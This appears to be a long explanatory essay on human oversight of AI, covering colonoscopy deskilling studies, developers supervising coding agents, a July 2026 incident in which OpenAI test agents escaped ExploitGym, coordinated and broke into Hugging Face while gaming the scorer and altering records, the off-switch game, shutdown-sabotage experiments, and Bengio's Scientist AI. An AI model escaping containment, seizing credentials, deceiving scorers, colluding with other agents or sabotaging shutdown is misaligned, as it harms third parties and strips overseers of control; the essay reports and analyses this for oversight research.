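A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from that of anything else that changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, and more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The researchers adjusted for both, but they did not know the reason for the examination for more than a third of patients. Zhou thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. She also points out that the study has no record of how long the endoscopists took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find.

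In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests workload as a possible cause of the fall in detection. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may be hurried or tired. The number rose because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic examinations, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than this. The patients from the waiting lists may also have differed from earlier patients.

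The results with the software switched on are a further reason for doubt. The detection rate was then 25.3 per cent, no better than the 28.4 per cent the same doctors had achieved before they had any software. Perhaps the doctors had come to search so much less actively that the software could not make up for it. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the rate with or without AI.

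The average also depends heavily on a few people. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent. Unusually high rates tend to drop towards the average when measured again, even if nothing has happened in between.

Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suppose that doctors who rely on the software become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when detection software was on, as if they were waiting for the box to appear. That would be a loss of attention more than of skill, and it might end soon after doctors stopped using the software.

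### Studies in Japan and Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth at least 5 millimetres across, so only changes in this share are comparable with the Polish figures.

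| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced endoscopists | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. The inexperienced doctors appeared to improve, but mostly because three of them, all with below-average detection rates, did few examinations in the last phase. When the analysis adjusted for who did the examinations, the odds of finding a growth were almost the same as at the start.

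Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using the software on other days, and that the effect may fade once the software is removed. The Norwegian results are also what one would expect if the software had never harmed anyone's unaided work.

The results do not rule out some harm. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. For the inexperienced doctors, about 17 months passed on average between the first phase and the last. Trainees normally improve over such a period, so a flat result could mean that they learned less than they otherwise would have.

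An earlier study also seems reassuring at first. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years, with software in half of the examination rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25 per cent before the software was introduced improved even without it, while the others' unaided performance did not change significantly.

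The doctors could have improved over the three years for other reasons, and the study had no comparison group that never used the software. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), adds that the endoscopists included no beginners and that some of the researchers had developed the software.

A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raises a different worry, that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. Doctors working without it found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. But for distraction to explain the whole gap in cancers, doctors using the software would have had to miss more than half of the cancers present, which is hard to believe. More likely, the two groups of patients differed despite the matching.

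Sánchez calls the evidence of deskilling a "signal", his term for a finding that rests on one study or on a design open to other explanations. That seems right. The Polish result justifies running a randomised trial, but not telling hospitals that the software erodes doctors' skills.

Loss of skill and attention is becoming harder to study because unaided work is becoming rarer. In a survey of 124 endoscopists in American veterans' hospitals, about three-quarters used detection software in more than 80 per cent of their screening and surveillance colonoscopies, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. A quarter of them worried about relying on it too much.

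### How developers supervise software agents

An endoscopist sees the image while the software analyses it, but a developer who gives a task to a coding agent usually sees the result only after the agent has made many decisions.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise such agents. All used agents at least weekly for their jobs. The interviews revealed four kinds of oversight:

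| Kind of oversight | What developers do | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Prior limits | Write standing instructions and list things the agent may not delete | They know little about how the agent works |
| Joint planning | Draft a plan with the agent, split the work into small tasks, supply key pieces of code | They cannot tell in advance how much detail the agent needs |
| Live monitoring | Glance at the agent's log and stop it if it runs unusually long | The agent's stated reasons may be wrong, and correcting it midway often fails |
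| Later review | Read the changed code, run tests, ask for corrections | They did not write the code, and each correction calls for another review |

Developers did much of this work before the agent started. They rarely watched it live, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. How carefully they reviewed the result depended on what it was for. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

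Reviewing an agent's code was hard even for people who could program. One developer wanted to make a small change, something like a font size, and first spent a long time working out the code. This is not deskilling, since the developer had lost no ability. People understand code better when they have written it, so someone supervising an agent is at a disadvantage from the first day.

### The shortcuts developers take

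To keep up, the developers used four shortcuts when reviewing an agent's work. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know.

Checking an agent's plan takes far less time than checking its code, but a reviewer who reads only the plan will miss any steps that depart from it, and agents sometimes act outside their instructions. Tests are better evidence because they run the code. However, they cover only the situations someone thought to test, and the agent may have written them. One developer said he would happily never look at the code again if people took full responsibility for the tests.

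Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the most worrying shortcut, because it removes the check where the developer is least likely to notice a mistake by chance. One participant released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and they "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if both learned from similar material and tend to make the same mistakes.

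Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that some shortcuts are unavoidable rather than lazy, because agents will always produce more than people can check in full. They say researchers should find out which shortcuts are safe. Their interviews cannot show this, since nobody counted the errors that each shortcut let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the study's own researchers did, and most had generous budgets and good tools.

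Their small tasks were also easier to review than larger projects are. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. A person reading 1,000 lines an hour full-time would need more than six years to finish. Nobody had to read them all, because Lean checked every proof, but most software has no check that strict.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues combine these problems into a broader argument, published in August 2026, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising an agent takes sustained attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing, and enough skill to judge it. Agents strain people's attention with long, fast streams of output and constant requests for permission, and people who delegate work get less practice at it. As a result, people become worse supervisors the longer they use agents, just as the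 agents take on more work.

The constant requests cause what developers call approval fatigue, in which users keep approving actions but stop reading what they approve. Hospital staff who receive too many sepsis warnings develop a similar alert fatigue. When they ignore a narrow tool like this, they lose the benefit of its advice, but the software does nothing further. An agent, however, acts on approvals even if its supervisor hasn't read the requests, so inattention gives it more autonomy than anyone intended.

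The argument also includes a feedback loop. Companies train models partly on people's approval. A tired supervisor may approve anything that reads smoothly, so training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next supervisor even less careful.

Some steps have much better evidence than others. The interviews and developers' own accounts of boredom and fatigue directly support the claim that people supervise agents superficially. However, the two papers are not fully independent, since Samir Passi worked on both. They also don't measure how many harmful actions people approve, or whether that number rises over months of use.

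The evidence that people lose their skills when they supervise AI agents comes mostly from other settings. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on automation, students and doctors, and a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model had lower brain connectivity. That study did not involve supervising an agent, and brain connectivity does not measure ability. The colonoscopy studies are more relevant because they measured professional performance, but they concern a narrow tool and their results conflict.

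Losing the ability to do a task is also different from losing the ability to supervise it. A developer who reviews an agent's code every day gets less practice at writing code but more at reading it. If good reviewing depends on regular writing, as many programmers would probably say, relying on the agent would weaken the developer's ability to supervise it too. If it does not, careful reviewing might maintain the skills that supervision needs, and the danger would come from careless reviewing. A study that tested developers on both abilities over a year or two could show whether reviewing depends on writing.

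The feedback loop is the most speculative part, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it only as potential. They cite evidence that users prefer models that agree with them and that agents sometimes conceal failures, but this does not show that tired supervisors have already made agents harder to oversee.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, whereas an agent requests permission to act while the rest of its plan is still under way. The distinction is fair, but it shows only that adapting will be harder.

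### Remedies for tired or unpractised supervisors

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the agents and the organisations that use them, some of which would protect supervisors' attention. An agent could ask for permission only when a decision needs human judgement, leave other decisions to automatic checks, and group related actions for review. Supervisors could take breaks, rotate between tasks and write down their own view before seeing the agent's.

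The more requests a supervisor has to review, the less time each one gets. If an agent makes 200 requests a day, spending ten seconds on each takes about half an hour, and spending a minute on each takes more than three hours. With only ten requests, the supervisor could spend three minutes on each in the same half-hour. But this works only if someone can tell in advance which actions are dangerous, because a harmful action outside the chosen ten would get no review.

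Organisations could also measure how well oversight works by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the supervisor catches. This is more informative than asking supervisors whether they are paying attention, but it takes many planted errors. A supervisor who caught 12 out of 20 might have a true catch rate from about 36 to 81 per cent, so a test of that size would detect only a drastic decline. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes.

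Recommendations include having people regularly do the underlying task without AI to preserve their skills. Most of these recommendations come from research on other kinds of automation, and supervisors of agents have yet to test them as a package. Users may also resist, since early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

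Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation" to "deskilling" in their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which has the same title as the Polish study. They argue that when software reliably spots growths, an endoscopist can spend less effort on scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They compare this to using calculators and autopilots, and say it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong.

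In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish researchers call their study "hypothesis-generating", but also mention research in which heavy automation weakened pilots' manual flying. This makes the autopilot an awkward example for the letter. People can forget long division because calculators are almost never wrong and another is always at hand, but a pilot may have to take over from the autopilot within seconds.

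Whether a skill is safe to lose thus depends on what happens when the machine fails. A mathematician who uses Lean does not need to be good at checking thousands of routine steps, but she still has to know whether the stated theorem is the one she meant to prove. A developer can probably forget the details of a programming language, but not how to recognise that a set of tests is missing something important. Hospitals also have to plan for days without software. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, told the Science Media Centre that a cyberattack could suddenly leave doctors without support they had grown used to.

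van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors regularly practise with the AI off, in routine work or in simulation, and that hospitals track results with and without it separately. Practice on real patients has a cost when the software helps. In Norway, inexperienced endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in about eight more patients per 100 when they used it. For their experienced colleagues it made no clear difference, so they could practise without it at little cost to their patients.

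## The July 2026 agent break-in and the problem of shutdown

Tired or unpractised supervisors may fail to notice what an agent is doing, but an agent may also evade them. In July 2026, without anyone telling them to, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### A hacking test with impossible tasks

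The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what its models can do, and it ran this one without some of the safeguards that its public products have. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

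ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks have no solution because the program cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents the company had launched found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety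 organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

The agents mainly wanted to find out how OpenAI would score them. They had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they had read a published description of the test and assumed that an automated scorer would reject flags obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that Hugging Face held information about the scorer. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 cited getting information about the scorer, or access to it, as a reason. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

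Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. A few refused to take part, but of the 533 agents already exchanging messages when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined it. None alerted a person, and the investigators found only three to six that considered doing so.

The figures on motives are less certain than those on scale. Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. They warn that it made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and might even have misled them.

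### Training pauses and a lawsuit

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later. One of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant that discovery was.

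OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also began requiring automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning in much of its training and testing. If monitoring triggers one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

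A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. It covered training and evaluation of the most capable models and lasted until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

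### Why most goals favour access and staying switched on

Some researchers expected this kind of trouble long before such agents existed. Their reasoning about goal-directed systems is known as the instrumental argument. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of completing its task if nobody interrupts it, and a 20 per cent chance of being switched off first. Its chance of success is 72 per cent if it leaves the off switch alone and 90 per cent if it disables the switch. The calculation is the same whether the task is curing a disease or making coffee.

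One argument for why an AI might resist shutdown is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces the argument to Stephen Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 that self-preservation would be a subgoal of most objectives. On his account, an AI could have a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody had programmed it to value its own survival, which some sceptics had denied.

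Access is useful in the same way. Passwords, computing power and information let a system do more, so they help with most tasks, including those that have nothing to do with computers.

The argument also depends on what actions a system can take. Epic's sepsis model can only produce a score, so it could not seek access even if it had a goal. A general agent that writes and runs its own code can take far more actions, and its developers may not have thought of them all.

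### What the incident supports

The agents' search for access fits the argument well. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 66 showed a broad interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, often with no clear idea of how these would help. Some reasoned that general capabilities might be useful to the group later. Agents also tried to alter records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small, successful tests of this.

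The agents' treatment of their own survival fits the argument less well. Some volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs, because the results would help others to cheat. An agent that cared only about completing its own task should have refused. Many volunteers had little to lose because they thought they had already ruined their chances of passing, but at least one agreed under pressure from others when much of its budget was still unspent. The argument could still apply to the group, because its shared aim of fooling the scorer outlasted any one agent.

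The agents also made little effort to hide from people. They altered records to deceive the automated scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they reasoned about how to avoid human detection. An agent whose main goal was to avoid shutdown would presumably have been more concerned about the people who could shut it down.

No one tested whether the agents would accept an order to stop. Many runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and those agents had no chance to react. When Hugging Face cut off access the next day, some of the remaining agents noted the loss and waited, but others went on to attack OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, when the company began stopping the test. The incident is therefore only weak evidence about whether agents will resist shutdown, although it is strong evidence that they will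 seek access nobody gave them.

### Whether better containment and incentives would be enough

A simpler explanation is that OpenAI tested dangerous models carelessly. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". On this view, OpenAI knew that its models could behave destructively, put them in a flawed test environment and failed to watch them properly.

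Much of OpenAI's own account supports this. The company says that its monitors of agents' reasoning were not running on the test, and that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

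Both figures may be optimistic. OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, and a new kind of misconduct might be harder to recognise. A hundredfold reduction would have left seven attackers instead of 700, though so few agents might never have found one another.

The agents also had bad incentives. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a task and nothing for giving up. On an impossible task, even a 1 per cent chance of cheating successfully is better than stopping. If correctly reporting that the task was impossible earned half a point, cheating would be worthwhile only if it worked more than half the time. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced them. The company now plans to reward models for identifying broken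 tasks and stopping safely.

This explanation is compatible with the instrumental argument. Poor containment explains how the agents got out, and bad incentives explain why they tried to pass the test by almost any means. The instrumental argument explains why that goal led them to collect credentials from an unrelated company.

The two accounts differ mainly over whether the problem will stay fixed. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The escape that led to the September pause supports this view, since it came after OpenAI had tightened its controls. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that training for effectiveness itself makes models more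 driven. If so, developers who correct one bad incentive will keep creating others.

Closer supervision has limits too. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that approving every action removes the benefit of using an agent, and that reviewing overall patterns may reveal harm only after it has happened. They want people to set rules in advance, including when the agent must hand a decision back, and to revise the rules after inspecting the results. But rules, like an off switch, work only if the agent complies, and ExploitGym's instructions already told agents to use only the specified flaw.

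### The off-switch game

Researchers call a system corrigible if it allows people to correct it or switch it off. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a way to adjust a system's goal so that the system would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best Soares's team could do was make the system indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

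Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried a different approach, a game in which a robot aims to satisfy one person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. The robot is considering an action that might be good or bad for her. It can act at once, bypassing her control; switch itself off, for a payoff of 0; or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits and she always judges correctly, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone.

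Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whichever kind of action it is. She allows a good action with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε = 6 − 10ε.

| Her error rate | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once | Robot's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 2 | Wait |
| 10% | 5 | 2 | Wait |
| 30% | 3 | 2 | Wait |
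| 40% | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | Act at once |

Waiting is better only while ε is below 0.4. At 0.5, her decision is no more informative than a coin toss, so the robot has no reason to preserve the switch.

The robot's confidence matters as much as her judgement. If it assigns probability *p* to the action being good, where *p* is at least one half, acting at once is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10ε. Waiting is better when ε is less than 1 − *p*, that is, when she is less likely to be wrong than the robot. A robot that is 95 per cent sure will wait only if she errs less than 5 per cent of the time, and one that is 99 per cent sure will wait only if she errs less than 1 per cent of the time. The same comparison determines whether a doctor's review improves a model's answers, if the doctor is equally likely to misjudge right and wrong ones.

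A robot in this game might bypass a person either because it is highly confident in its own choice or because it rates her judgement as poor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Because the car can work out what it should do and the toddler cannot, nobody would want the car to offer the toddler an off switch. The danger is that an overconfident machine would treat a competent adult the same way.

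"The Off-Switch Game" proves that if the person is perfectly rational, the robot never gains by disabling its off switch, and that it strictly gains by keeping the switch if it thinks its action could be either good or bad. But designers cannot simply make the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that exaggerates its uncertainty chooses worse actions. The loss grows with the number of options, and a general agent has a great many.

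Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. Much of their analysis also assumes that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that these assumptions are usually unrealistic and works out the robot's choice without them. The example above shows that the trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the person's errors does not depend on the bell curve.

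### When the machine knows something the person does not

A more serious objection is that the original game assumes the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that without this assumption, a robot may do better to bypass even a perfectly rational person whose aims it shares.

Their example is an assistant that helps a woman to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant does not. The assistant has a piece of code and knows whether it is the legacy or the modern kind, and she does not. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

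| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average value is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2, for an expected value of 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the expected value rises to 1.75. Mistakes with legacy code are minor, so asking about it wastes a good opportunity more often than it prevents harm.

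If the person has all the information the assistant has, it can always defer to her without losing any value. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving her only some of the missing information can make the assistant defer less, as can letting the two exchange short messages. This is a concern wherever software has data that its supervisor has not seen, though a hospital might still prefer to lose some value to keep control.

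The game also leaves out the human's time and the delay caused by asking. In the first example, waiting for a perfect judge is worth 4 more than acting at once, so the robot would act without her if the loss from her time or the delay were greater than 4. For an agent that takes thousands of small steps, even a tiny loss per question could outweigh the benefit of asking about most steps.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their model can learn what the person wants only from whether she uses the switch. If it had another way to find out, it might disable the switch, learn what she wants and then decide for itself.

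Other researchers have looked for corrigibility that does not depend on uncertainty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi ranks a machine's values so that preserving human control comes before its task, however valuable the task is. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by Elliott Thornley for agents that have no preference between a shorter and a longer run, and so no reason to give anything up for a longer one. It also describes Paul Christiano's idea that rewarding deference during training could make corrigibility stable. Of the three approaches, Christiano's fits current language models best, because developers already shape them by rewarding behaviour, but the learned deference might fail in situations unlike those in training.

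### How far the game describes language models

Developers train a language model on text and then reward some of its behaviour. They don't program it with a list of possible human wishes and a probability for each. The model may therefore resemble the robot in the game in some situations but not others, and when it writes "I'm not sure", it is not necessarily calculating whether to defer.

The July incident differs from the game in a more basic way. The robot's goal in the game is to do what the person wants, so it would stop if it learned that she disapproved. Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack was unauthorised, but they continued it anyway. Making them less certain of what people wanted would not have helped, because they already had enough information to stop but gave it too little weight.

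The agents did defer to one another. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent told it to. In another case, an agent asked the group whether to email a dataset's owner, and dropped the idea when a second agent objected that this would be manipulative. A designer therefore has to make sure that an agent accepts correction and that the correction comes from the right people.

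The results of laboratory shutdown tests are more mixed. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that it could finish. Google DeepMind researchers re-examined the test in *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity*. When they told the models clearly that allowing shutdown took priority over the maths, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting. They conclude that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive.

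Commenters on the post disagreed about how reassuring this is. One argued that the instrumental argument never required a lasting drive, and that the risk is much the same if a model works out anew in each task that shutdown would prevent success. A defender of the study answered that such a model is far easier to control, because a developer can tell it that human instructions come first.

Later experiments support both sides. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that in another Google DeepMind study, self-preserving sabotage almost vanished when the prompt did not stress the importance of the goal. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz used no such language, and some models still interfered with the shutdown of other models. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model it had a good history with. Neither the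 off-switch game nor a simple drive to finish a task predicts this behaviour.

ExploitGym's instructions were also clear, but they told agents that any other method would fail the test, which an agent trying to pass could treat as one more obstacle. They did not state that staying within bounds mattered more than passing. The large improvement with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software suggests that such guidance can help, but OpenAI changed both at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the instructions.

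## Scientist AI, a proposal for a general predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants to build a machine that has no goals, unlike those in the off-switch game, which might resist correction. His Scientist AI would answer questions on almost any subject, as a large language model does, but each answer would be the probability that a statement is true.

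Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. It started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that it has received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a system would be very unlikely to become dangerous of its own accord.

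### Goals that nobody intended

Scientist AI is intended to avoid implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that a system's designers never specified and may not be able to see in its answers. Its proponents attribute this behaviour to two standard stages of training. A language model first learns to continue text by people, who write to persuade, impress or protect themselves, so it may learn to imitate those aims along with the facts. Developers then reward it for answers that people approve of. If patients give higher ratings to a chatbot that calls their symptoms harmless, training will favour reassurance whether or not it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* traces flattery in current models to this second stage.

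In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes agents in recent incidents as coordinating towards goals that nobody had specified. The July break-in only partly fits this description, because the agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say in *The Scientist AI* that agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. A highly intelligent system without goals would have no reason to use its affordances in one direction rather than another. LawZero therefore wants Scientist AI to be as intelligent as possible, with few affordances and no goals.

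### Separating claims from facts

The design begins with the training data, where software rewrites each source as a record of something that happened. A web page stating that the Earth is flat becomes "this site claimed in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proved statements are entered as plain facts. Bengio and colleagues call this contextualisation, and they specify what the software must achieve but not how to build it.

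A neural network called the Predictor then learns to estimate probabilities from these records. It starts from random settings, not from an existing language model, and Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a random network is very unlikely to have coherent goals. A second component, the Explainer, proposes hypotheses that might explain a record, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each. If the record contains a claim, one of the hypotheses must be that the claim is true. Hypotheses are scored on how well they explain the data as a whole, so "the drug works" scores well if it explains trial results, doctors' habits and patients' reports together.

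The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a starting estimate and the evidence. Suppose a supplement is given a 10 per cent chance of working at the start. Its sellers would advertise it whether it worked or not, so a thousand advertisements leave the estimate at 10 per cent. Suppose also that a trial would succeed 80 per cent of the time if the supplement worked and 5 per cent of the time if it didn't. A successful trial then raises the estimate to 64 per cent (0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045)). A model that imitates text might repeat the advertisements because they are so common in its training data.

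### Training that ignores consequences

The design's central rule, consequence invariance, forbids developers to reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of the effects its answers have in the world. They may train it to predict consequences, including those of its own answers, but they score it only on how closely it approximates the posterior for a fixed set of data. Even choosing between two saved versions based on how they performed after release would break the rule.

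If later events show that an answer was wrong, developers can add those events to the data for the next Predictor. An answer can therefore influence the next Predictor, but the Predictor that gave the answer gains nothing from that influence.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version of the rule, based on symmetry. For example, a number might move one step left or right at a time, with the Predictor's announced forecasts affecting the direction and the two sides otherwise alike. A Predictor that fully met the formal rule would have to treat left and right as mirror images. If it pulled the number towards +5 on one side, it would have to pull equally towards −5 on the other, so it could not steer the number to +5 from every starting point. It could still steer the number to 0, because that treats both sides alike. The formal rule therefore blocks only some kinds of steering, and Bengio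 and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to test from a system's answers.

### A forecast that changes the outcome

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much they invest and how hard everyone works. Without a forecast, the chance of success is 40 per cent. The table uses Heitzig's formula for how people react to the forecast. Its last column gives the expected squared error, a common way to score forecasts, where lower is better.

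| Forecast announced | Chance of success afterwards | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 40% | 31% | 0.22 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |

The forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 per cent are all accurate once announced. If developers scored a predictor on what happened next, it would score higher by announcing 10 per cent than 80, because a 90 per cent chance of failure leaves less uncertainty than an 80 per cent chance of success. Announcing 90 per cent would score as well as announcing 10, so the score would not favour the forecast that helps the founder. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that even a system whose only goal is to reduce its future prediction errors has an incentive to control events and to manipulate users into asking easier questions.

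Under LawZero's rule, the Predictor answers a separate question for each possible announcement, such as how likely success would be if the forecast were 80 per cent. A forecast *q* is consistent if

*q* = *Q*(success | do(announce *q*)),

where *Q* is the Predictor's estimate and "do" means that someone makes the announcement, whatever the evidence. Developers train these estimates towards the posterior from past data and never score the Predictor on what happened to the start-up, so ruining it would earn nothing. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

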